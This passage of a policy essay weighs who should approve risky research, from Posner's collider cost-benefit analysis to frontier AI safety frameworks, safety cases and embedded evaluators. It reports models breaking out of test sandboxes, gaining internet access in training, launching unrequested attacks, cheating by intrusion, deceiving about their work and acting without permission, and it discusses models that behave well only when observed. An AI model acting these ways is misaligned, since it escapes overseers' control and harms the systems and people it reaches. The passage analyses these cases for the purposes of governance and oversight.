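| None | $500 million | −$100 million |
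| Annual risk of 1 in 500 million, the CERN group's bound | $10 million | +$400 million |
| Annual risk of 1 in 500 billion, Brookhaven's lowest bound | $10,000 | +$400 million |
| Benefits of $200 million a year and no risk at all | none | just below zero |
| Value of a life 40 to 100 times higher | $20 billion to $50 billion | −$20 billion to −$50 billion |
| Construction cost left out | $500 million | +$500 million |

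Posner assumed that RHIC carried an annual risk of 1 in 10 million. With his other figures, it breaks even at about 1 in 12 million, and nobody could tell those two risks apart. Parson says Posner interpolated his number between the CERN and Brookhaven figures, using an early draft of the Brookhaven report. But both figures were bounds on the risk, so a cost-benefit test based on them does not show that RHIC's costs outweighed its benefits.

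Posner seems to have treated an upper bound as an estimate again when he spoke about the book in Washington. According to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, he said Brookhaven's scientists had initially estimated a 1-in-500,000 chance of disaster. The scientists had published that figure as an upper bound. The magazine also complained that he left out later calculations that put the risk far lower.

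Parson calls the reduced value of life Posner's "strangest proposal". The usual method already accounts for people paying less to avoid a smaller risk, because the payment shrinks in proportion to the risk. Posner also cut the value placed on each unit of risk, and Parson finds none of his reasons remotely persuasive. Restoring a conventional value makes RHIC look far worse. But using the CERN group's bound as well gives a result between break-even and a loss of about $600 million, so correcting both inputs still doesn't settle the matter.

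The last row of the table covers the advice to close RHIC. Brookhaven had spent the $600 million by 2004, and closing the collider would not have recovered it. Each further year of operation would have brought $250 million in benefits, against $130 million in running costs and $60 million in expected losses. On Posner's figures, then, RHIC should have stayed open, and his calculation was at most an argument against building it.

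The benefits are at least as uncertain as the risk. Parson notes that Posner later suggested the benefits might be close to zero or even negative. If so, RHIC was a waste of money even if it was perfectly safe.

Posner's method works much better for asteroids than for colliders, because astronomers can track asteroids and count old craters, while nobody has a record of past collider disasters. He put the annual chance of a strike that would kill 1.5 billion people at 1 in 250,000 and valued each life at $2 million, which gives an expected loss of $12 billion a year. The United States, which did most of the world's asteroid detection, was spending $3.9 million a year on it. The expected loss is about 3,000 times the spending, so it would still be much larger even if the inputs contained large errors. A full analysis would also have to ask how much protection extra money could buy.

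Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies how people judge risks, thought this was the weakest part of the book. In *Thinking about the indeterminate*, Fischhoff (2005) asks how anyone can know that society is doing too little about the risks if nobody knows how large they are. He thought economics could still help people frame the decision, for instance by making them say whether a future life counts for as much as a present one, but that it could not find the best answer without a usable probability.

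The Harvard physicist Gary Feldman, quoted in The Harvard Crimson, said that the strangelet risk was so close to zero that comparing it with benefits was not helpful. He may have been right about the risk, but someone has to establish that before dropping the comparison. Posner objected to who got to do so.

Parson's deeper objection is that the decision about RHIC was not really about money. More spending can reduce the danger from asteroids, but the only evident way to remove the risk from a collider is to stop or restrict the research. People who disagree about doing that may disagree about whether a society should pursue knowledge boldly or show restraint. Parson doubts that adding up what each person would pay can settle such a dispute, and he suspects that officials would mostly use the figures to justify a decision they had already made. He thinks the calculation helps to frame the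 questions but not to answer them, which seems right. Posner considered what the collider was worth, which Brookhaven's panel had not done, but his numbers cannot support his verdict.

### A board that could forbid projects

Posner suggested that Congress consider a law covering research in specified fields, such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics. In the passage Kapusta quotes, every project in those fields would go to a "federal catastrophic-risks assessment board", which could forbid any that posed "an undue risk to human survival". Stone stresses that Posner offered his remedies for discussion and did not expect anyone to adopt them at once.

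Posner's plan comes close to the proposed rule because the review is compulsory and the verdict is binding. A list of fields would be easier to apply than the word "conceivable", but someone would have to keep it up to date, and Posner himself thought dangerous AI was decades away. The board would have to decide how much risk is "undue", whereas Kent would have settled that beforehand.

Posner knew that the numbers would often be poor, so he used what he called the "tolerable windows" approach, in which reviewers who cannot find the best level of precaution rule out levels that are grossly too low or too high. He applied it to an upgrade Brookhaven was planning, which would produce collisions at up to 40 times the existing rate. He concluded that Brookhaven should postpone the upgrade while physicists did more research, and hoped that neutral experts would carry out a careful cost-benefit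 analysis before anyone decided on the funding.

Such a board would need people who understand both the science and the law. Posner wanted law schools to train more lawyers comfortable with scientific methods. Kapusta liked the idea, but observed that the few law students with a scientific background usually go into patent law, which pays better.

*Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a libertarian review in Mises Daily, predicts that politics would corrupt the board's analysis. It argues that ending public funding would end the risk from RHIC, since the US government owned the collider and private companies had little reason to build one. This is a fair warning about a government that reviews its own projects, but it is little help with frontier AI developers, most of which are private companies. The review also partly concedes that private projects can need outside limits. In a note,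 it considers an imaginary private collider with a 1-in-100-billion chance of destroying the Earth, and accepts that the owner should probably not be free to run it because nobody could confine the harm to people who had consented.

### Livermore's Catastrophic Risk Review

The White House already has an office that checks cost-benefit analyses, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). In *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), the legal scholar Michael Livermore proposes building on it. He argues that the main obstacle to sensible decisions about catastrophes is institutional, and that better formulas would not remove it.

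An agency that wants to issue a major regulation analyses the costs and benefits, and OIRA reviews the result. But OIRA generally waits for an agency to propose something. If no agency proposes a rule on dangerous AI, nobody calculates the costs and benefits or reviews the decision to do nothing. Livermore grants that the formulas have faults. At a discount rate of 5%, for example, a trillion-dollar loss 500 years from now counts for about $25 today. However, correcting this would make no difference if no agency drafts a regulation.

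He gives several reasons why agencies neglect catastrophes. Some risks fall between agencies, and in 2022 no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI. An agency that acts must gather evidence, consult the public and defend itself in court, but it is very hard to sue an agency for doing nothing. Politicians answer to living voters in one country, while most of the people a global catastrophe would harm live elsewhere or have not been born. Politicians can also ignore small annual risks for their whole careers, even though these risks add up. A one-in-a-million annual chance of an asteroid strike, for example, adds up to about 5% over 50,000 years.

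Livermore's draft presidential order would require each agency to submit a plan for identifying catastrophic risks within its remit, and it lists AI as a possible source. OIRA would convene a working group to invite public comment and, within 300 days, recommend new regulations or laws. The group would look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs. Livermore rejects a more precautionary test because he thinks critics would see it as outside OIRA's purview.

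OIRA has taken the initiative before. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies about a dozen public letters urging them to act, one of which helped bring about trans fat labels on food. Under Barack Obama, it coordinated a search for outdated rules, and agencies found several hundred possible reforms that were expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore calls these efforts useful but doesn't claim they were transformative, and he warns that OIRA would need more staff because it already struggles with its workload.

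The Catastrophic Risk Review would examine what the government does and fails to do, but would not judge individual projects. It could not forbid Marlin, the hypothetical drug-discovery model, though it might recommend that Congress create a body with that power. Livermore wants someone to examine government inaction, such as the lack of a law to stop a private company from building a dangerous system.

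His account also partly supports the libertarian worry about politics. During Donald Trump's first term, the White House told agencies to repeal two rules for each new one, without requiring that the changes produce a net benefit. OIRA answers to the president, so a president who orders a Catastrophic Risk Review can also steer it, and the next president can end it.

### Approval on the model of medicines

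Medicines regulators judge each product individually. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with evidence from controlled trials, that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a similar agency for software, which could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. The approval system in Science Focus applied the same idea to the large-scale deployment of AI.

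Under both proposals, the decision comes at release. But the FDA also has an earlier check, which is closer to prior review. Before a company first tests an experimental drug on people, it must usually submit its laboratory and animal results and its plan for the trial. The agency then has 30 days to stop the trial. For AI, the equivalent would be a check before a large training run.

The comparison is weaker on evidence. Drug trials usually start with a few dozen volunteers and work up to hundreds or thousands, so the agency can count how many patients improve and how many suffer side effects. If the drug is dangerous, the harm is mostly limited to those who took it. An AI regulator could also count a model's ordinary errors, and perhaps measure some of its benefits, but it could not run repeated trials to see how often the model causes a global catastrophe.

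### The US review of dangerous pathogen research

The United States has tried to weigh risks against benefits in one field where an accident might kill millions. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered a bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" research said it would help scientists recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines, while critics feared a virus might escape from a laboratory.

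In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, then hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to analyse the risks and benefits.

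Gryphon's analysts produced a report of about 1,000 pages. They could model how an outbreak might spread from a laboratory, and so estimate how much more dangerous an altered virus would be than a natural one. They could not confidently estimate how often a laboratory would start a pandemic, because they had too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. The risk of theft or deliberate misuse was even harder to quantify. They described the benefits mostly in words, since the value of an experiment for future vaccines depends on later discoveries. As a result, nobody could subtract the costs from the benefits the way Posner had for RHIC.

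The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, used the analysis to sort experiments into groups. In May 2016 it concluded that only a small subset posed risks serious enough to need extra oversight, and recommended that the government review those before funding them. It also accepted that some studies should not go ahead, because their benefits could not justify the risks.

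The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review process in December 2017, and the pause ended. A panel of government officials would consider whether the benefits of a proposed experiment justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question, then advise the agency funding the experiment. The process covered only research that the department funded, so privately financed laboratories could ignore it.

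By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Two came from the laboratories of Kawaoka and Fouchier, and the public did not learn that the panel had cleared them until *Science* reported it in 2019. The department did not publish the reviewers' names, so outsiders could not check whether they had a stake in the work. Few projects reached the panel because the funding agency first had to decide that an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more dangerous pathogen. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised that wording as too vague. In practice, the officials who applied this test decided far more cases than the panel that weighed the benefits.

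The government issued a broader policy in 2024 that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready, and gave officials 120 days to write one. That deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement.

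## The case for developers deciding under outside scrutiny

Frontier developers currently decide whether to train and release a model, and outsiders check some of their claims. There is a serious argument for this arrangement as more than a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. A government that misses its own deadline for a policy on pathogens may be poorly suited to supervise a technology that changes every few months.

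Developers know their systems better than anyone else because they have the model, its training records and the engineers who built it, and they can watch it at work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some staff began using a model trained for very long tasks, it failed in ways that the pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then let a limited group use the model again. A board that had only read the plans would have been very unlikely to foresee failures that surprised the people who made the model.

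Developers can also change their rules quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking skill in its internal rules. It had already been monitoring Astra's use of software tools during training and testing, and now extended that monitoring to all other uses. The US government, by contrast, took more than three years to replace its 2014 pause on virus research with a review process.

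These points don't give the public a reason to take a company's word, so the case for letting developers decide also depends on third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its systems or check its safety claims. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition had the knowledge, but no outside organisation checked their work.

### From capability test to sign-off

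The leading developers have published safety frameworks that explain how they make these decisions. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, compared three of these frameworks in an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they had much the same structure.

The company lists the dangers it worries about and sets a capability threshold for each one. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Unlike a risk threshold, it doesn't specify a probability of harm. Staff test the model during training, before release and afterwards, and try to draw out its full capabilities. If the model crosses a threshold, the company has to add safeguards. The company's framework also sets conditions for halting development or release if the safeguards are too weak.

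OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, as AiNews explains, and a board committee oversees the process. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, Google DeepMind similarly sends its response plans to internal councils, and Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and to a trust that helps choose the board's members.

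OpenAI's trigger is much narrower than "conceivable", because the company sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. In 2025 three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put a model's ability to copy itself or undermine its own safeguards in a separate research category, because these dangers did not yet meet the criteria. The framework would therefore have covered the skill with pathogens of Marlin, the invented drug-discovery model, but not its ability to escape the company's control. OpenAI had a practical reason for this, since staff cannot apply a threshold to something they cannot measure, but a danger that nobody can measure yet may still be large.

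### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

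Astra got a perfect score on a public test of whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found ways through both. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

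The safeguards had to stop two kinds of harm, one of which was a criminal using Astra to carry out an attack. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relies on further layers of monitoring for the rest, and at first it offered the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers.

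The other risk is that Astra might attack something without being asked to. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol very hard or impossible tasks and left them a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI decided that the safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

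The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that Astra behaved worse than the older Sol, although OpenAI's own test had found it much better behaved. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reports that the institute tested Astra before release with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The tests differed, and the institute counted completed attacks, so Astra's higher figure may partly reflect greater skill. Still, OpenAI's test alone would have given a misleadingly simple picture. The institute published its result on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, and had no power to delay the release.

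OpenAI had already trained Astra when it made this assessment, so the model did not go through prior review. But the framework did lead OpenAI to pause some of Astra's training for two weeks after a breach during testing in July, and to hold back a larger training run for future versions until 28 August.

### Whether the remaining risk is worth taking

OpenAI's reviewers have to say that the safeguards reduce the risk "sufficiently", and the company's leaders decide what that means. The reviewers do not have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is or show that the benefits outweigh it. OpenAI does consider benefits informally. *Path to Astra* explains that the model can help defenders find and fix flaws, which is a reason to release it despite some danger. OpenAI also admits that risks remain, so in Kent's terms it is claiming that the risk is acceptable, not negligible.

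In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, drops that promise and relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

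A respectable argument for the change to Anthropic's policy is that if a careful developer stops while a careless one carries on, the careless one ends up with the most capable model, and the world may be no safer. But every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The revised policy comes closer than OpenAI's framework to requiring a judgment about whether a risk is worth taking, because Anthropic has to compare the danger of going ahead with the danger of falling behind. However, Anthropic makes that comparison itself, and it has a commercial interest in not falling behind.

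OpenAI has a similar escape clause. In 2025 it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to check first that the danger had changed.

Both companies still act as though pausing is an option. OpenAI stopped training some of its models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, putting itself at a competitive disadvantage, while saying it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. These are real sacrifices, but each company chose when its pause started and ended.

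OpenAI has said that developers alone should not decide whether to build AI that improves itself without human involvement. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company says nobody should pursue such AI until it is safe, and that any decision to proceed must depend partly on "informed democratic choices" about the benefits and risks. The same reasoning seems to apply to other systems that could cause a global catastrophe.

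### Safety cases and affirmative safety

A company that follows a framework can pass its own tests without explaining why the system as a whole is safe. A safety case is meant to supply that explanation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where accidents kill people, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to decisions about both development and release.

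The developer starts with a claim and breaks it down into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. For Marlin, the main claim might be that it will not release a dangerous pathogen. The company could argue that Marlin lacks the skill to design one, that it cannot order materials without a person's approval, and that monitors would catch any attempt in time. It would need test results to support the first, an inspection of the ordering system for the second, and trials with planted attempts for the third. Critics can then challenge specific claims. If they show that Marlin can forge an approval, the second claim fails, and everyone can see how much the main claim still depends on the other two.

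A safety case requires the developer to argue that its activities are safe, but someone still has to decide how safe is safe enough. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators decide. A regulator would list categories of risk and set a threshold for each, and the developer would have to show that its activities stayed below all of them. If the evidence was inconclusive, the developer could not go ahead. American nuclear regulation is similar. A reactor's designers have to show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years.

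They set a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for AI escaping human control, which they say could lead to human extinction. They stress that the figures are only examples, and they do not say whether the limit applies to a year, a model or a company's entire work. The threshold matches the company's own estimate for Marlin, which came to 80,000 expected deaths.

Much of *Affirmative safety* concerns the evidence a regulator might accept. Good behaviour in tests is one kind, but a model may behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest testing the developer's tools for examining a model's inner workings. Researchers would train some models to follow instructions sincerely and others to follow them only when they infer that someone is watching, so that both groups gave identical answers. The developer would have to use its tools to tell them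 apart. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on model internals that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. A strict regulator would probably have had to refuse every very capable system at that time, which supporters of the proposal may regard as the correct result. Wasil and colleagues also want evidence about the organisation, including its information security and emergency plans.

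OpenAI moved some way towards this approach on 28 September 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing well. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to predict than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

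Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The team that wants to run the training writes the safety case, and another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it and separately assesses the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a serious alarm goes off during training and nobody acknowledges it in time, the run pauses automatically.

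The dissenting report serves much the same purpose as the second team in Calogero's method. Neither Brookhaven nor CERN appointed such a team, so OpenAI's plan improves on what the physicists did. The individual vetoes are also stricter than a majority vote. But the dissenter and the people with vetoes all work for OpenAI. The board's safety committee and auditors are supposed to be able to inspect the case, but Bu doesn't mention a veto for them.

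The guidelines apply earlier than a check before release would, which makes them closer to prior review. But the company has already trained a base model on large amounts of text by then, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, adds that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before it goes to the public. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves some doubt about how often it will.

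In September, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is evidence that its internal checks can stop a release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it normal because the model would not have been good for users. The decision was therefore partly a refusal to release a poor product, which makes it weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous but very profitable.

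By December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing limits for the whole industry. Before its models passed each agreed level of capability, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. They said society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. InfoCom reports that they left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

One proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories would struggle to compare their scores, and that the measure misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores but calculated them with internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

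### The embedded evaluators

Experts broadly favor outside checks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists, only 8% of whom worked in industry, about 27 measures against four kinds of large-scale risk. Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that third-party audits before release would reduce it, and between 51% and 78% said the same of limits set by a third party that would trigger an immediate halt. Risk assessments before training were also on the list but were not among the eight measures that stood out. Respondents were asked to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it, which is a generous assumption about present practice.

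In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice; six people for four months | Sees only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
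| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Covers one run, where METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour; six weeks | Cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The access is much better than outsiders usually get. OpenAI will share unreleased models, copies saved partway through training, source code and monitoring records where an assessment needs them. METR can decide what to look for within its one run. Apollo Research will publish two reports, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out what its staff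 expect to publish and the terms they will work under.

The restrictions are substantial, however. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has agreed not to suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, though readers of its reports would not learn what was left out.

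Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but says this is not the access Altman promised. He points out that the evaluators are there for a short time, cannot read the company's internal messages, and have no mandate to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the terms a retreat. They have an obvious quarrel with the company, but the published terms support their claim. The lack of a mandate to check compliance seems the most serious omission, because the case for letting developers decide depends on someone checking whether they keep their promises.

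OpenAI picked all four evaluators, and none of them can block a training run or a release, so their influence depends on what they publish and whether anyone acts on it. It is also unclear whether an evaluator can be independent of a company that chooses it and often pays it.

### Duties under the EU code, the White House Accord and state bills

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further in one respect. Signatories must define in advance what level of risk they consider acceptable and justify their choice. They may continue developing or selling a model only if its risk meets that standard. The code therefore requires a limit fixed beforehand, as Kent wanted, but lets the developer set it.

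The code also calls for qualified independent evaluators to test the riskiest models. The developer appoints them and must give them enough access to do the job. Developers can forgo this outside testing in some cases, for instance if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed, or if they have searched and found nobody suitable. The evaluators cannot block a model, but the European Commission can order a developer to restrict one or withdraw it from the European market under the AI Act.

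OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the code and a Californian transparency law. The risk assessments it describes apply to models OpenAI has released. They cover internally used models only in some cases, where the danger is that the model might get round human oversight. A company can therefore follow this procedure without fully assessing a model before training starts.

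President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but they police themselves and nobody can enforce the Accord in court (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). OpenAI counts its four embedded evaluators towards its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On OpenAI's reading, a signatory can choose its own evaluators and negotiate what they see, and no auditor can stop a project.

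State legislators have tried to strengthen auditing. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer could choose one of these bodies, and a certificate would give it some legal protection if someone later sued over harm. The body could refuse or withdraw certification, but the developer could still release the model without it. California's AB 1405, in its original form, would have required auditors to register with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. It is a sensible complement to a duty to hold audits, but it does not create that duty.

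Illinois's SB 315 would require frontier developers to submit to outside audits. Their value would depend largely on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who checks only whether a company has followed its own framework can find violations but cannot object that the framework is too weak. An audit also reviews what a company has already done rather than deciding whether it may begin.

OpenAI itself now wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and supports state laws until then (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a body for safety standards by early 2027.

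### Breaches during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the working systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models also reached real organisations during tests. An outside contractor was running some of the tests in which models breached real organisations.

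The breaches count against the claim that developers know their systems best. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous activities, and had not covered every test. It later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. So OpenAI had the means to prevent the breach but misjudged where the danger was. An independent reviewer might have asked why a test of hacking skill had weaker protection than a public product. But hiring outsiders isn't enough, since the contractor's tests went wrong too.

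OpenAI's response supports the other half of the argument, that developers can act quickly. It stopped the riskiest work at once, rebuilt its test environments and expanded its monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. No regulator could have redesigned the company's systems in that time. OpenAI also let METR investigate, and METR published an account of how the agents had behaved.

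On 20 September a model in training got through a gap in the new restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI may dispute the count and what it proves.

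None of these breaches came near a global catastrophe. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had seen damage to its seals on earlier flights. He argued that a fault nobody fully understands is a warning even if it has not yet caused a disaster, and that surviving it once does not guarantee surviving it again. OpenAI's incidents fit that description fairly well, because the agents did things that the test designers had not expected. A review held just before release would not have covered the September breach, which happened while the model was still in training.

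## Two cases against giving experts the decision

Some critics agree that experts can report how large a risk is, but say experts have no right to accept that risk on everyone else's behalf. Others think that requiring approval in advance would block too much harmless and useful work, whoever sat on the panel. Both groups oppose giving a panel of disinterested experts the final decision, but the first wants AI development to meet a further requirement, while the second wants fewer requirements.

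### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

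*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the early signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Frank Wilczek, whose remark about strangelets started the scare at Brookhaven, also signed, and tens of thousands of other people followed.

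Under the proposed rule, a favourable verdict from one panel is enough. The statement requires agreement across the scientific community, and even then the public could refuse. It also gives scientists a smaller role, because they would judge only whether superintelligence can be built safely, and others would decide whether it is worth building. But the statement covers far fewer systems. Even if Marlin, the invented drug-discovery model, could release a pathogen, the ban would not cover it unless it also outperformed people at nearly everything else.

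Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who signed, described this as a demand for adequate safety measures, rather than a ban in the usual sense, on a technology that its own developers say might cause human extinction. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that no developer had asked humanity for permission. He said the institute had asked, and people found it unacceptable.

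### Häggström's taxi

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had set out a fuller version of the consent argument two months earlier. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi as the bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse.

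Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5. Nobody could reliably estimate the danger from GPT-5, far more lives were at stake, and the driver had at least asked his passengers. Häggström thinks Altman therefore had more reason for restraint than the driver. But GPT-5's benefits were also far greater than saving five minutes, so the comparison of stakes is less one-sided than he suggests. OpenAI released the model that month and no catastrophe followed, but as with the Moon and the strangelets, this shows only that disaster was not nearly certain.

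He also sees a parallel between the study of atmospheric ignition and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The study found the danger very unlikely and then called for more work. In the report, OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was "probably" not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and said the risks needed further research, but it released the model anyway.

Häggström would accept some risk, but he wants developers to show convincingly that it is small before they release a model. He borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses it for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, since AI might help humanity survive other dangers. Häggström won't name a figure, but says his is far below the present risk, which he judges to be well above 10%.

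He also warns against spending the whole allowance on each new model. If every release carried a separate 2% risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be less than even:

$$0.98^{35} \approx 0.49$$

The proposed rule has the same problem. A panel that reviews one system at a time could apply its threshold correctly in every case and still let the total risk grow far beyond what its members would accept.

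Häggström starts his discussion of consent with medicine, where a doctor needs a patient's informed agreement. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on why this requirement doesn't transfer well to large projects. If everyone affected had a veto, nobody could ever build anything that affected many people. Without a veto, some people bear a risk they can't opt out of, and Hansson thinks that arrangement shouldn't be called "informed consent".

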